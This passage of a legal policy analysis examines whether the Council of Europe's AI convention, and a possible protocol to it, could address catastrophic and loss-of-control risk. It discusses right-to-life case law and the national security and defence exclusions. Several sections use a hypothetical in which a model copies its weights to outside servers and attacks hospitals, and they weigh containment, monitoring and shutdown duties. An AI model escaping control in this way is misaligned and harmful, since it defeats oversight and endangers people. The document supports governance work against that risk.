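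The amending protocol makes much larger changes. The Council of Europe's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (2018) replaces most of the convention's main articles, adds a duty to report serious data breaches, and lets a committee of the Parties evaluate what each Party has done. It also removes the provisions that let states exclude certain kinds of data by declaration, and cancels the declarations already made. The aim was to leave every Party with the same text.

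That aim led to a demanding rule on entry into force. Under Article 37, the 2018 protocol enters into force once every Party to Convention 108 has ratified it, or after five years if at least 38 have. Drafters had reason to want a fallback, because the amendments to the convention that the Committee of Ministers approved in 1999 needed every Party's acceptance and never took effect. Under the protocol, those amendments will have "lost their purpose" once it enters into force.

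The fallback has been available since October 2023, but the protocol is still four short of the 38 ratifications needed to use it. In May 2026, Moldova became the 34th state to ratify (Council of Europe, *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+*, 2026). Ratifications have slowed sharply since 2023. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* lists nine between April and November 2023, none in 2024, two in March 2025 and only Moldova's since. At the rate of the past three years, the 38th would arrive around 2030.

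The threshold caused most of the wait. Additional protocols usually need five ratifications, and at least 22 states had ratified before April 2023. With a threshold of five, the new rules would have been in force for years among the states that wanted them. The other states would still be under the 1981 text, which the drafters were trying to avoid.

The protocol amending Convention 108 contains three provisions that could be useful for an AI protocol. States may declare that they will apply it provisionally, before it enters into force, in their relations with other states that have made the same declaration. A state that joins Convention 108 now must also accept the amending protocol, so the number of Parties outside the protocol cannot grow. Under the amended convention, the Committee of Ministers could unanimously decide that some later changes would take effect after three years unless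 a Party objected. The AI convention's amendment article has no equivalent procedure.

Amending the AI convention in its early years would be easier than amending Convention 108 has been. If the AI convention had six Parties, an amending protocol would need six ratifications, and a clause like the one for new Parties to Convention 108 could bind every Party that joined later. That would be the best time to amend the convention itself to remove its exclusion for research on unreleased models. But governments still considering ratification might then decide to stay out, and losing many of them would seriously weaken the convention.

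### How long an AI protocol might wait

Ratification of the AI convention has been slow, but not unusually so. Bosnia and Herzegovina became the first member state to ratify it on 28 October 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The EU has also ratified it, and the convention needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from member states. If it received all three in December 2026, it would enter into force 2.6 years after opening, about the same as the Oviedo and Budapest conventions. But the Oviedo Convention already had four ratifications at the AI convention's present age.

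A threshold of five ratifications does not guarantee that a protocol will enter into force quickly. Besides the protocol on cloning, the Oviedo Convention has three others with the same entry rule. The protocol on biomedical research took 2.6 years to enter into force, and the one on organ transplantation took 4.3. The protocol on genetic testing, which opened in 2008, took 9.6 years because the fifth ratification, Portugal's, did not come until March 2018. The research protocol now has only 13 ratifications and the transplantation protocol 15, compared with 31 for the convention itself.

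The median wait is 3.1 years across these four biomedicine protocols, the two on cybercrime and the 2001 protocol on data protection, counting the electronic evidence protocol as still waiting. The sample is small and covers very different subjects, so it supports only a rough estimate. If drafting began in January 2028 and took as long as it did for the AI convention, a median wait would bring an AI protocol into force in the second half of 2033. If drafting took only as long as it did for the cloning protocol, the AI protocol would take effect in early 2032.

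A test or capability threshold fixed in the AI protocol's text could be out of date before the protocol bound anyone. If the length of task that AI agents can complete kept doubling about every seven months, it would double about five times during a median wait. The cloning ban did not become obsolete during the three years before its fifth ratification, because the act it prohibited stayed the same. Drafters of the AI protocol could put the technical details in an annex and let the parties update it without a new round of ratifications, perhaps through a no-objection rule like the one in the data protection protocol, but with a deadline much shorter than three years.

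## Does a human-rights treaty reach catastrophic and loss-of-control risk?

The convention probably covers catastrophic risk, because a disaster that killed many people would interfere with their right to life. But its duties give governments so much discretion that a state could meet them while doing little about loss of control. How much a protocol would have to add depends on how broadly one reads the convention and on what human rights law already requires states to do about dangerous activities.

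### The narrow reading

Article 3(1) limits the convention to AI activities with the "potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law", and Article 1 states the treaty's aim in similar terms. In the explanatory report, the drafters say that they did not intend to regulate AI technologies as such (paragraph 12) or to create new human rights or human rights obligations (paragraph 13). A government that wanted to keep frontier AI out of the convention would argue from these passages that the treaty applies existing rights to systems that make or shape decisions about people, and that a model that escapes its developer is a problem for technology regulators.

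The dangers the drafters mention, such as discrimination and state repression, fit the narrow reading. So do the sensitive uses the Council of Europe lists, including welfare payments, credit checks, recruitment, asylum decisions and targeted advertising. In most of these, an AI system helps decide something about a person. None of the examples involves mass death or a system acting against its operator.

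The preamble mentions human health and the environment, but only as "wider risks and impacts" that the convention should encourage states to consider. An opponent of a protocol could argue that catastrophic risk belongs in the same category, outside the binding articles.

### The broad reading

Article 4 supports a broader reading. It requires each Party to have measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with its obligations to protect human rights under international and domestic law. For the Council of Europe's 46 members, those obligations include Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The United States, Canada and Japan are not parties to that convention, but they have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also protects life. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, or escaped human control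 and disabled hospitals, it would interfere with the right to life in any ordinary sense.

The explanatory report also supports this reading. Its list of perils is only illustrative, and the drafters say they knew that AI would bring challenges "not yet foreseeable at the time of drafting". They say they applied the treaty to the whole lifecycle of AI systems partly to cover future risks. Paragraph 12 keeps the focus on systems that could interfere with human rights, which rules out regulating AI for its own sake but still allows regulating it because it might kill people.

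Catastrophic risk also includes the breakdown of essential institutions, which would threaten democracy and the rule of law. The Convention's text is less helpful here because Article 5(1) concerns AI systems "used to undermine" democratic institutions, which fits a person misusing a system better than a system that nobody controls.

The broad reading of the treaty's scope is more convincing. However, because the drafters wanted to apply existing human rights obligations, the content of Article 4 depends largely on what those obligations already require.

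### What the right to life already requires

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a state to refrain from unlawful killing and to take reasonable steps to protect people's lives. Lawyers call the second duty a positive obligation. The leading judgment on dangerous industries is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004).

Maşallah Öneryıldız lived in a slum beside a rubbish tip in Istanbul. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*, a 1991 report found that the area did not comply with Turkish regulations and that residents faced several hazards. In April 1993, methane at the tip exploded and caused a landslide that buried nearby houses and killed 39 people, including nine members of Öneryıldız's family. The Court held that Turkey had violated the right to life (Article 2). *Asserting the Right to Life* describes this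 as the first successful Article 2 claim in an industrial context.

The Court's reasoning extends beyond rubbish tips. InforMEA, an environmental law database, summarises the duty as applying to any activity, "whether public or not", that could put life at stake, and especially to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. A private AI laboratory could fall under the general duty, but it is less clear whether it would count as an industrial activity that is dangerous by nature. A guide to the Court's environmental cases, prepared by its registry and not binding on the judges, lists activities the Court has treated as hazardous (European Court of Human Rights, 2025). They include releasing water from a reservoir during heavy rain, testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, making rocket fuel and decommissioning weapons. The legal scholar Stoyanova (2025) reported in *Council of Europe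 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the Court had not yet given a judgment on harm from an AI system.

When an activity is dangerous, the state's first duty is to have suitable rules for it. According to the European Court of Human Rights, these must govern licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision, and require those involved to take practical precautions. They must also protect the public's right to information and provide procedures for finding technical shortcomings and human errors. The authorities must then follow the rules themselves. A law that licensed frontier training runs, set security standards for model weights and required incident reports would have much the same structure.

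*Budayeva v. Russia* (2008) extended the duty to natural hazards. Mudslides killed several residents of Tyrnauz, in the Caucasus, in July 2000, after the authorities had failed to repair a damaged mudslide barrier or set up the warning posts that experts had requested. The Court found that Russia had violated Article 2. For natural hazards, the duty arises if the danger is "imminent and clearly identifiable", even though the state did not create it. A similar argument could apply to a model that escaped from a foreign company. A government that knew the model was attacking hospitals might have to warn them and help defend their networks, even if it had no power over the developer.

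*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024) concerned a global danger spread over decades. An association of older Swiss women and four individual women complained that Switzerland's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The Court upheld the association's complaint and criticised gaps in Switzerland's regulations, including the lack of a national carbon budget. It based the decision on Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life, and did not decide whether Switzerland had violated the right to life. It rejected the four women's complaints because climate change had not affected them personally enough.

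This is the best precedent for a duty to regulate before a catastrophe. The Court required Switzerland to have a proper regulatory framework even though the country produces a small share of the world's emissions and nobody could say which heatwave would kill which person. It had accepted that there were "sufficiently reliable indications" that human-caused climate change exists and seriously threatens human rights, and that states know this and can act.

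### The limits on foreseeability and causation

The evidence on loss of control is weaker. To engage the right to life, a risk must be serious and "real and immediate" (in climate cases, "real and imminent"). For the European Court of Human Rights, a real risk is a genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat, and an imminent threat must be close in both place and time. The Court also asks whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of the danger.

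Knowledge would be the easiest of these to establish for frontier AI. Governments have backed international reports that describe loss of control, and at least one leading developer has published an assessment of the risk from its own models. It would be harder to show that the threat was sufficiently ascertainable, because experts disagree widely. Imminence might be harder still, because METR judged the risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models to be low, though such a judgement might be out of date before a court case was over.

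The Court has become more flexible about proof. *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025) concerned many years of illegal dumping, burying and burning of hazardous waste in Campania. The Court did not require the residents to prove that a particular pollutant had caused a particular illness, because the authorities knew about the pollution and the residents had long lived in the affected towns. But the waste was certainly there, and only its effects on each person were uncertain. With loss of control, experts also disagree about whether the hazard exists.

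Cross-border harm is another difficulty. In *Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal* (2024), six young people in Portugal brought a climate case against Portugal and 32 other states. The Court accepted that climate change is an existential problem and that emissions in one country harm people in others, but held that the applicants were within Portugal's jurisdiction only. If a model escaped from a British company and killed people in Portugal, their families would therefore struggle to hold Britain responsible before the Court, although it left open how it would treat more localised cross-border damage.

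The Court does not require a state to prevent every accident, even when the state knows of a real danger. States have wide discretion in difficult technical fields, and the Court will not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. Stoyanova makes the same point about Article 4 of the AI convention. The explanatory report calls it an obligation of result, but under human rights law, harm alone never proves a breach. A court also considers what the state knew, whether acting could have made a difference and whether it would have been reasonable to act. A government could therefore argue that stopping a profitable training run to reduce an uncertain risk would have been a disproportionate burden.

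The case law would be easiest to use after a disaster. If people died when a model escaped, and a regulator had known that the company's system for monitoring its models did not work but had done nothing, *Öneryıldız* would be a close precedent. Article 2 could still apply if nobody had died, but the claimants would have to show that they already faced a serious and imminent danger. Few people could show that while the model was still inside a company's data centre.

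### Applying Articles 12 and 16 to an escaped model

The convention's articles on risk do not depend on a victim bringing a case. They can be checked against a hypothetical scenario in which a developer's engineers use an unreleased model to write software, and the model copies its weights to outside servers. The exemption for research on unreleased systems might exclude this scenario altogether, but it is still useful to know what the articles would require if they applied.

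Article 12 requires each Party to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs. These measures could include requirements for adequate quality and security throughout the lifecycle. In its commentary, the Council of Europe says developers should treat safety and security as core requirements, and mentions cybersecurity, technical standards and schemes for checking compliance. A state could rely on the article to require strong protection for model weights and limits on a model's network access, which would make it harder for a model to escape.

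Reliability describes loss-of-control risk poorly, because a model could write excellent code for months and still copy itself elsewhere given the chance. Stoyanova also notes that Article 12 requires states only to promote reliability, not to ensure it.

Article 16, on managing risks and impacts, is more useful. The table applies each of its clauses to the same case.

| Clause | What it requires | Where it helps | Where it falls short |
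|---|---|---|---|
| 16(1) | Measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks | Covers potential as well as actual harm | Each state chooses its measures |
| 16(2)(a) | Due account of context and intended use | Context can include the model's access to code and computers | Escaping is not an intended use |
| 16(2)(b) | Due account of severity and probability | An escape could be extremely severe | Gives no rule for severe but unlikely harm |
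| 16(2)(c) | Considering stakeholders' views where appropriate, especially those of people whose rights may be affected | The commentary includes outside technical experts | Potentially affects everyone, so no group is an obvious choice |
| 16(2)(d) | Repeating the process throughout the lifecycle | The lifecycle includes development and testing | Sets no interval or capability level for a new assessment |
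| 16(2)(e) | Monitoring for risks and adverse impacts | Could include checking what the model does on company computers | Sets no standard for how well monitoring must work |
| 16(2)(f) | Documenting risks, impacts and how the developer manages them | Gives regulators a record to examine | Does not require publication |
| 16(2)(g) | Testing, where appropriate, before first use and after significant changes | Could reveal dangerous abilities; the commentary mentions access for independent auditors | The model might escape before its developer makes it available |
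| 16(3) | Measures that seek to ensure states adequately address adverse impacts | Could cover the response to an escape | Leaves "adequately" undefined |
| 16(4) | Assessing the need for a moratorium, ban or other measure on certain uses | Could cover giving a model unsupervised access to outside networks | Does not clearly cover training, and each state decides which uses are unacceptable |

The severity of the potential harm is the strongest basis for action. The Council of Europe says in its commentary that the duration and reversibility of harm are "very important", and loss of control could be permanent. But Article 1(2) also lets states adjust their measures to the probability of harm, and the commentary leaves them to balance competing interests. A state that considered loss of control very unlikely could require only brief documentation and still argue that it had complied.

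The reference to intended use is a weakness because the developer in this case intends the model to write software. An assessor who started from that purpose would probably look for insecure code or leaks of personal data. Article 16 does not forbid the assessor from asking what the model might do against its developer's wishes, but it does not clearly require this.

Article 16(4) is the only clause that mentions a ban. If a state considers a use of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, it must assess whether a moratorium, a ban or some other measure is necessary. The cloning protocol, by contrast, prohibits the act itself. A state could still define a use that addresses loss of control, such as running a model that can copy itself when there is no effective way to shut it down, but training such a model or storing its weights is hard to describe as a use. The commentary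 suggests considering other ways to reduce the risk first and reviewing any ban as circumstances change, so it would allow a pause until a developer had demonstrated adequate containment.

The wording closest to loss of control is in the commentary on Article 15(1), which guarantees procedural safeguards to people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects. The Council of Europe explains that, where appropriate, human oversight should include "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", and that the system should respond to its human operator. This would be a sensible requirement for the escaped model, but the passage concerns systems that make or substantially inform decisions affecting human rights, and a model writing code inside a company may make no such decision before it escapes. A protocol could turn the passage into a binding duty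 that does not depend on a decision about a particular person.

### How HUDERIA scores risk

States that want help with Article 16 could use the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), which sets out four elements: an analysis of the system and its context, consultation with stakeholders, a detailed assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to mitigate them. The Council of Europe does not intend it as an aid to interpreting the convention.

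Assessors consider the severity and probability of each possible harm. Severity is made up of scale (how serious the harm would be), scope (how many people it would affect and for how long), and reversibility (how far those people could return to their earlier situation).

Human extinction or a permanent loss of control would rank as high as possible on the first three. HUDERIA also prompts assessors to consider whether a system could affect people globally, whether malicious actors could misuse it, and whether "capability escalation" might allow people to put it to new uses. If a design does not rely on well-understood validation methods, HUDERIA treats this as an additional risk that may call for independent review or a closely supervised trial. For systems that make or inform decisions affecting human rights, it suggests constraints to stop them from exceeding their intended scope on their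 own.

Probability is difficult to weigh because HUDERIA has no fixed formula for combining the four variables. Assessors may use calculations, matrices or qualitative judgement. Suppose a team estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance that a model will kill ten million people. Multiplying the two numbers gives an expected loss of 100 lives, which would justify considerable effort. Another team might use a matrix that treats any probability below 1% as negligible, and would give the same risk no further attention. Both approaches are compatible with HUDERIA, which allows assessors to stop after the first element if the impacts they find are "insignificant or unlikely".

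The guidance on estimating probability makes this worse because it bases the estimate largely on the amount and quality of information indicating that a risk is likely to materialise. This approach works for a recruitment tool, because earlier tools have left a record of errors. No model has yet caused a catastrophe, so the evidence on loss of control is thin, and an assessor could give it a low score even if its true probability is unknown.

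HUDERIA's first preference is to avoid harm, then to mitigate it, then to restore the people affected to their earlier position, and finally to compensate them. Only the first two would be of much use against mass death. HUDERIA also encourages assessors to ask early whether anyone should develop or deploy the system, which is the right question for a dangerous model. But the project team may answer that question, and for such a model the team would work for the developer.

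HUDERIA could therefore handle a low-probability harm to everyone if its users chose a suitable method, but it does not require them to. Part of this gap would be easy to fix, because the Council of Europe describes the lists of risk factors as open-ended and expects to adapt them as technology develops. CDNET could propose that assessors never discard an irreversible, global harm solely because it seems unlikely. This would be much quicker than negotiating a protocol, though developers could ignore it.

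### What the negotiators removed

Stoyanova compared the published drafts of the convention with the final text and concluded that the negotiators had lowered the level of protection.

The first draft, from June 2022, distinguished between significant and unacceptable levels of risk. It would have directly banned some systems with unacceptable risks, and fully or partially banned others if no other measure could reduce the risk. The revised draft of January 2023 no longer included these categories. The first draft also provided for national supervisory authorities whose procedures could lead to a ban on a system. The final text requires only independent "mechanisms" to oversee compliance and leaves their form to each state. Specific rights for individuals, including access to records and human review, were removed in July 2023.

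A catastrophic-risk protocol with capability thresholds and a regulator able to halt a project would restore ideas that the negotiators considered and dropped. This counts against its prospects, but only moderately. The negotiations were confidential, so Stoyanova could not establish why the provisions disappeared or which states objected. Civil society groups blamed the involvement of states such as the United States. Governments may never have agreed to the stronger provisions, since the committee's chair and secretariat prepared the revised draft and the committee stressed that it did not reflect the final outcome of negotiations.

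Stoyanova also argues that a treaty without risk categories is not necessarily weaker. Under the EU's AI Act, a system listed as high-risk can avoid that classification if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. A general duty has no such list of exceptions, and courts can make it more precise as cases arise. This is a fair defence of the convention for asylum or welfare decisions, which produce many disputes, but it is less persuasive for loss of control, because courts may have no cases to decide until it is too late.

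### Are rights the right basis for prevention?

Scholars disagree about whether human rights law is well suited to AI. The main objection to using it for catastrophic risk is that rights work best when an identifiable person complains about something a state has done or failed to do. Stoyanova notes that AI's wider social effects go beyond human rights law's focus on specific harms to "specific identifiable individuals". Article 14 of the AI convention has the same focus. It provides for complaints, and for enough information to let people contest decisions that an AI system has made or substantially informed, but these measures would not help someone whom an escaped model might kill in the future.

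The objection is weaker after *KlimaSeniorinnen*, in which the association's claim succeeded even though the individual women's claims failed. But the Court distinguished climate change from other problems of cause and effect, and it might not make the same allowance for AI.

A state's duty to prevent harm arguably exists whether or not anyone complains. *Öneryıldız* reached the Court because people had died, but Turkey's duty to regulate the rubbish tip arose before the explosion. A protocol could impose a similar duty on states directly. The AI convention does not let individuals complain to an international court, so a protocol's duties would apply without anyone having to prove they were a victim. States could also owe those duties to one another, which would avoid some of the difficulty with cross-border jurisdiction in *Duarte Agostinho*.

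A human-rights basis would help supporters answer the objection about the Council of Europe's mandate, because they could cite more than twenty years of case law requiring states to regulate dangerous private activities. A protocol might also influence that case law, because the Court regularly consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. A government that had ratified a protocol on loss of control would find it difficult to argue later that the danger was unforeseeable, so some governments might hesitate to ratify.

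The right to life therefore gives a catastrophic-risk duty a sound legal basis but very little technical content. A protocol would have to supply capability thresholds and tests, because neither the Court's case law nor Article 16 contains them.

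## What do the national security and defence exclusions leave out?

Article 3(2) of the convention lets each Party choose whether to apply the treaty to AI activities related to its national security interests. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether. States that ratified a protocol could agree to narrow the security exclusion among themselves. The defence exclusion would be harder to get around, because the Council of Europe's own remit excludes national defence.

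### How the two exclusions work

The exclusion in Article 3(2) covers activities "related to the protection of" a Party's national security interests. According to paragraph 32 of the Council of Europe's explanatory report, it applies "regardless of the type of entities" that carry out the activity. A company that adapts a model for an intelligence service could therefore fall within the exclusion, as could the service itself.

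The exclusion applies only "if and insofar" as an activity relates to protecting national security. The convention still covers a dual-use system, which has both security and other purposes, insofar as its developer or user intends it for the other purposes. It also covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. If an intelligence service and a hospital buy the same model, a Party can exclude the service's use but not the hospital's.

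Article 3(2) also contains an "understanding" that the excluded activities will comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the Party's democratic institutions. This adds little protection against loss of control, because human rights law has no containment standards for AI models. An intelligence agency could run a powerful model with no tested way to shut it down and still argue that it had complied.

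Other Parties would struggle to check how a government uses the security exclusion. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the text for the Parliamentary Assembly, Ævarsdóttir (2024) pointed out that Parties have no duty to report on their use of the exclusion. They don't have to declare it either, so a government could exclude a project without telling anyone.

Article 3(4) is shorter and has no conditions. It leaves everything to do with national defence out of the convention. The drafters took its wording from Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute, and note in paragraph 36 that international law still applies to defence AI. A government may apply the convention's standards to its armed forces under its own law, but it would have no obligation to the other Parties to keep doing so.

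Some activities could fall under either exclusion. A military intelligence unit that uses a model to look for weaknesses in foreign networks, for example, is arguably engaged in both national security and defence. Its government would have good reason to call the work defence, because the defence exclusion in Article 3(4) does not include the understanding that activities are conducted consistently with international law.

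### How the wording widened

The negotiations began with a draft that excluded defence but not national security. In the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the committee's chair proposed leaving out systems "used for purposes related to national defense". National security appeared only as a ground for restricting certain procedural rights, such as human review of a decision, and any restriction had to be necessary and proportionate. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in January 2023, kept the defence exclusion and did not add one for national security.

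Six months later, the chair proposed dropping the defence exclusion too. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) would have let states restrict the treaty's principles for security or defence reasons only where their domestic law and international obligations already allowed it. The chair thought this was possible, but the committee had not yet discussed the proposal and governments had not accepted it.

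By December the defence exclusion was back, and negotiators had four competing clauses on security to choose from. The table compares those clauses, from the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), with the final text and the replacement Ævarsdóttir proposed in April 2024.

| Text | What a Party could leave out | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, option A | AI systems that protect "essential" security interests, including through foreign intelligence | Only "if" the activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions |
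| December 2023, option A2 | AI systems in activities that "seek to protect" an essential security interest | Only "if" the activities comply with international law |
| December 2023, option B | Measures that the Party itself "determines are necessary" for security | Consistency with the Party's international obligations |
| December 2023, option C | Provisions whose restriction is justified by activities "necessary" to protect essential security interests | Only "if" the activities comply with international law |
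| Final Article 3(2) | Activities "related to the protection of" security interests | An "understanding" that the activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions |
| Ævarsdóttir's proposal | As option C, but for security or defence interests, essential or not | Only "if" the activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions |

The final text most resembles option A, but each change loosened the wording. The final text drops "essential", requires only that an activity be related to protecting security, and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that", which sounds more like an assumption than a condition.

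The defence exclusion also became broader. The December draft, as published by the Council of Europe, excluded AI systems "used for purposes pertaining to national defence". The final version excludes all "matters relating to" defence, which could include a defence ministry's research on a general-purpose model that has no military use yet.

Observers had little chance to contest these changes. According to Ævarsdóttir, a drafting group open only to potential Parties settled the final compromises on scope at the very end of the negotiations, leaving the full committee no time for meaningful debate.

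### The objections

Civil society organisations opposed both exclusions throughout. In July 2023, Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), a Swiss digital rights group, published a joint statement calling for a convention with no exemption for security or defence. In spring 2024, Amnesty International, the European network of national human rights institutions and the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner criticised broad exemptions. The commissioner accepted that there could be exemptions but wanted each to be lawful, necessary and proportionate.

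The Conference of INGOs (CINGO), which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, noted in *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* that the United States, Canada, Japan and other non-European states would not be bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. They would therefore escape its tests unless the AI treaty repeated them. This responds to a defence that supporters of the exclusion could offer, that the European Convention binds intelligence services anyway. The conference suggested either leaving national security out of the text, so that national courts could weigh it under existing treaties, or listing it as a ground for necessary and proportionate restrictions.

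This is the most important objection for frontier AI, because the leading developers are American and individuals cannot sue the United States in an international court under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

Campaigners also wrote to Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, arguing that if Washington feared a conflict with American law, it should seek an exception for itself instead of asking every other government to give up safeguards. Babická and Giacomin report in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* that the European Commission also lobbied for an exclusion, covering systems developed exclusively for security and defence, to match the EU's AI Act. Campaigners warned in Stop Killer Robots' *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention* that exemptions in both texts would leave a "huge regulatory gap",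 though they accepted that some other rules would still apply.

Ævarsdóttir's proposed clause would have replaced Article 3(2) and allowed Article 3(4) to be deleted. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe debated the report on 18 April 2024 and adopted its opinion, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), by 66 votes to none, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention a month later with both exclusions intact.

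### Could a protocol narrow the security exclusion?

This would be legally straightforward. As with the research exemption, a protocol could set aside Article 3(2) for its own duties among the states that ratified it.

Few governments would open their intelligence services to the scrutiny that companies face, so a conditional exception is more realistic than full coverage. The Council of Europe already has a model in the protocol amending Convention 108. Under Article 11 of the amended text, exceptions for national security and defence must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. States can exempt this work from some of their data protection regulator's powers and from evaluation by the other Parties, but they must provide independent and effective domestic review.

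Suppose an intelligence agency runs a frontier model that can write code and reach outside networks. Article 3(2) lets its government leave the project out of the Convention. A clause modelled on Convention 108 would still let the government keep the agency's targets and methods from other Parties, but the government would need a law authorising any exception and a reason why the exception was necessary. A domestic reviewer with security clearance could then ask whether anyone had tested the shutdown procedure. The need to keep the agency's use of the model secret would rarely justify skipping that test.

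The amended Convention 108 has two weaknesses as a template. It is not yet in force, so no one knows how well its security clause will work. Also, most European countries have experienced data protection regulators, but few people outside the leading companies and a handful of government institutes can judge whether an AI model is properly contained.

A stricter clause could also mean fewer ratifications. globalgovernance.eu's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* describes a pattern of human rights treaties with more rigid terms attracting fewer states. The protocol amending Convention 108 has 34 ratifications, which suggests that many governments can accept conditions on security work but does not show whether those conditions deterred others. An AI protocol could reduce this risk by letting each state claim exceptions from particular duties, as suggested in the letter to Blinken, instead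 of giving every state a general exclusion.

### Does the Statute put defence out of reach?

Article 1(d) of the Statute limits what the Council of Europe may do, and governments are very unlikely to change it. But the limit may be narrower than Article 3(4) of the Convention suggests.

Babická and Giacomin, of the International Commission of Jurists, read Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute as covering sovereign matters such as military spending, weaponry, alliances and the conduct of operations. They argue that human rights remain within the Council's remit even when soldiers are involved. The European Convention on Human Rights supports their argument, because Article 15 lets states suspend some rights in wartime, which would be unnecessary if the treaty did not apply to war. The European Court of Human Rights has also treated atmospheric nuclear tests as a hazardous activity,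 which supports the same conclusion.

The amended Convention 108 is an even closer precedent. It expressly covers processing personal data for defence purposes, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it without changing the Statute. Ævarsdóttir likewise saw no need to change the Statute before deleting Article 3(4).

These precedents all concern the effects of military activity on people's rights. A protocol could probably follow them by requiring a state to protect the public from accidents at a defence laboratory, for example by securing a model's weights and warning other countries if the model escaped. A cap on military models' capabilities would look much more like a rule on weaponry, and opponents would have a strong case that Article 1(d) forbids it.

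Even the modest version would face political resistance, because the governments that would vote on a protocol are largely those that chose the broad wording of Article 3(4) in 2024. The Parliamentary Assembly has called for reflection on regulating AI in security and defence, but its resolutions do not bind governments.

The protocol's parties could also work around the limit by signing a separate agreement, outside the Council of Europe, that applies the same safety duties to their armed forces. The Statute restricts only the organisation, so its members are free to make agreements elsewhere. In 2023 the Assembly similarly regarded the meeting of states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as the right place to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. But a separate agreement would require a second negotiation, and some governments would sign only the protocol.

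The simplest solution is to place the protocol's duties on the company that develops a general-purpose model. The company would have to test the model and secure its weights before anyone, including a defence ministry, received a copy. The protocol would not regulate what the ministry did afterwards. It also would not cover models that armed forces train themselves, but it would not require reinterpreting the Statute.

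### Frontier models as security assets

In 2026 the United States began to treat the leading commercial models as matters of national security. An executive order of 2 June set up what Just Security describes as a voluntary framework for reviewing and sharing frontier models, and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export controls, which governments normally use to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers.

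The Brennan Center (2026) called this a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recounts that, in practice, the public lost access to both models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration reportedly approved a broad launch in early July.

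The Center for American Progress, a policy organisation critical of the administration, regards this as in effect a licensing system. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Whatever its motive, the government used security powers to decide who could use a commercial product.

Export controls do not by themselves bring a model within the national security exclusion in Article 3(2). Under the explanatory report, the exclusion depends on an activity's purpose, and a company that trains a model to sell to the public has a commercial purpose even if its government considers the model dangerous. But the exclusion covers activities "related to" protecting national security, which is a loose test that each Party applies first. A government could argue that testing a controlled model, reporting its failures and sharing it with foreign evaluators all meet that test.

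A protocol would be most vulnerable where it depends on sharing models. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the administration had not published its framework and that it was unclear whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a company could not give another country's safety institute access to a model without breaking its commitments at home. A protocol that required shared testing would need to state which obligation comes first.

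The discovery of flaws in widely used encryption raised the same problem with information. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the flaws to the US government and were consulting it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They said that the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer, post-quantum standards.

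The government had mentioned the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December, and the two companies supported its call to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. Their statement followed a week of conflicting warnings that had unsettled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

People in every country rely on this cryptography, yet the companies mention reporting the flaws only to the US government. Keeping such findings to a small group makes sense, since an early leak would help attackers before anyone could replace the vulnerable systems. But if a protocol required Parties to warn one another about dangerous capabilities, this situation would arise regularly, and a government could cite Article 3(2) to keep the warning to itself. The protocol would work better if it let a state withhold technical details but required it to tell the other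 Parties that a danger existed and what to do about it. In this case, the public advice to move to post-quantum cryptography conveyed much of that information without revealing the flaws.

### Four cases

The table shows how the two exclusions apply to the situations most likely to cause disputes. It omits the separate exemption for research on unreleased models.

| Case | Under the convention | What a protocol could do |
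|---|---|---|
| An army trains and uses its own targeting model | Outside, under Article 3(4) | Perhaps require protection against accidents; probably not limit capability or military use |
| An intelligence agency uses a commercial model | The Party may leave out the agency's use; the company's sales to other customers stay in | Allow only necessary and proportionate exceptions, with independent review at home |
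| A government body tests a commercial model for dangerous behaviour | Normally in, as the work of a public authority; the Party may claim Article 3(2) if the test serves national security | Cover all safety tests, but let states withhold sensitive results |
| A company sells a model that its home state calls strategic | In, insofar as the intended uses are unrelated to security | Provide that export controls or a "strategic" label do not remove the developer's duties |

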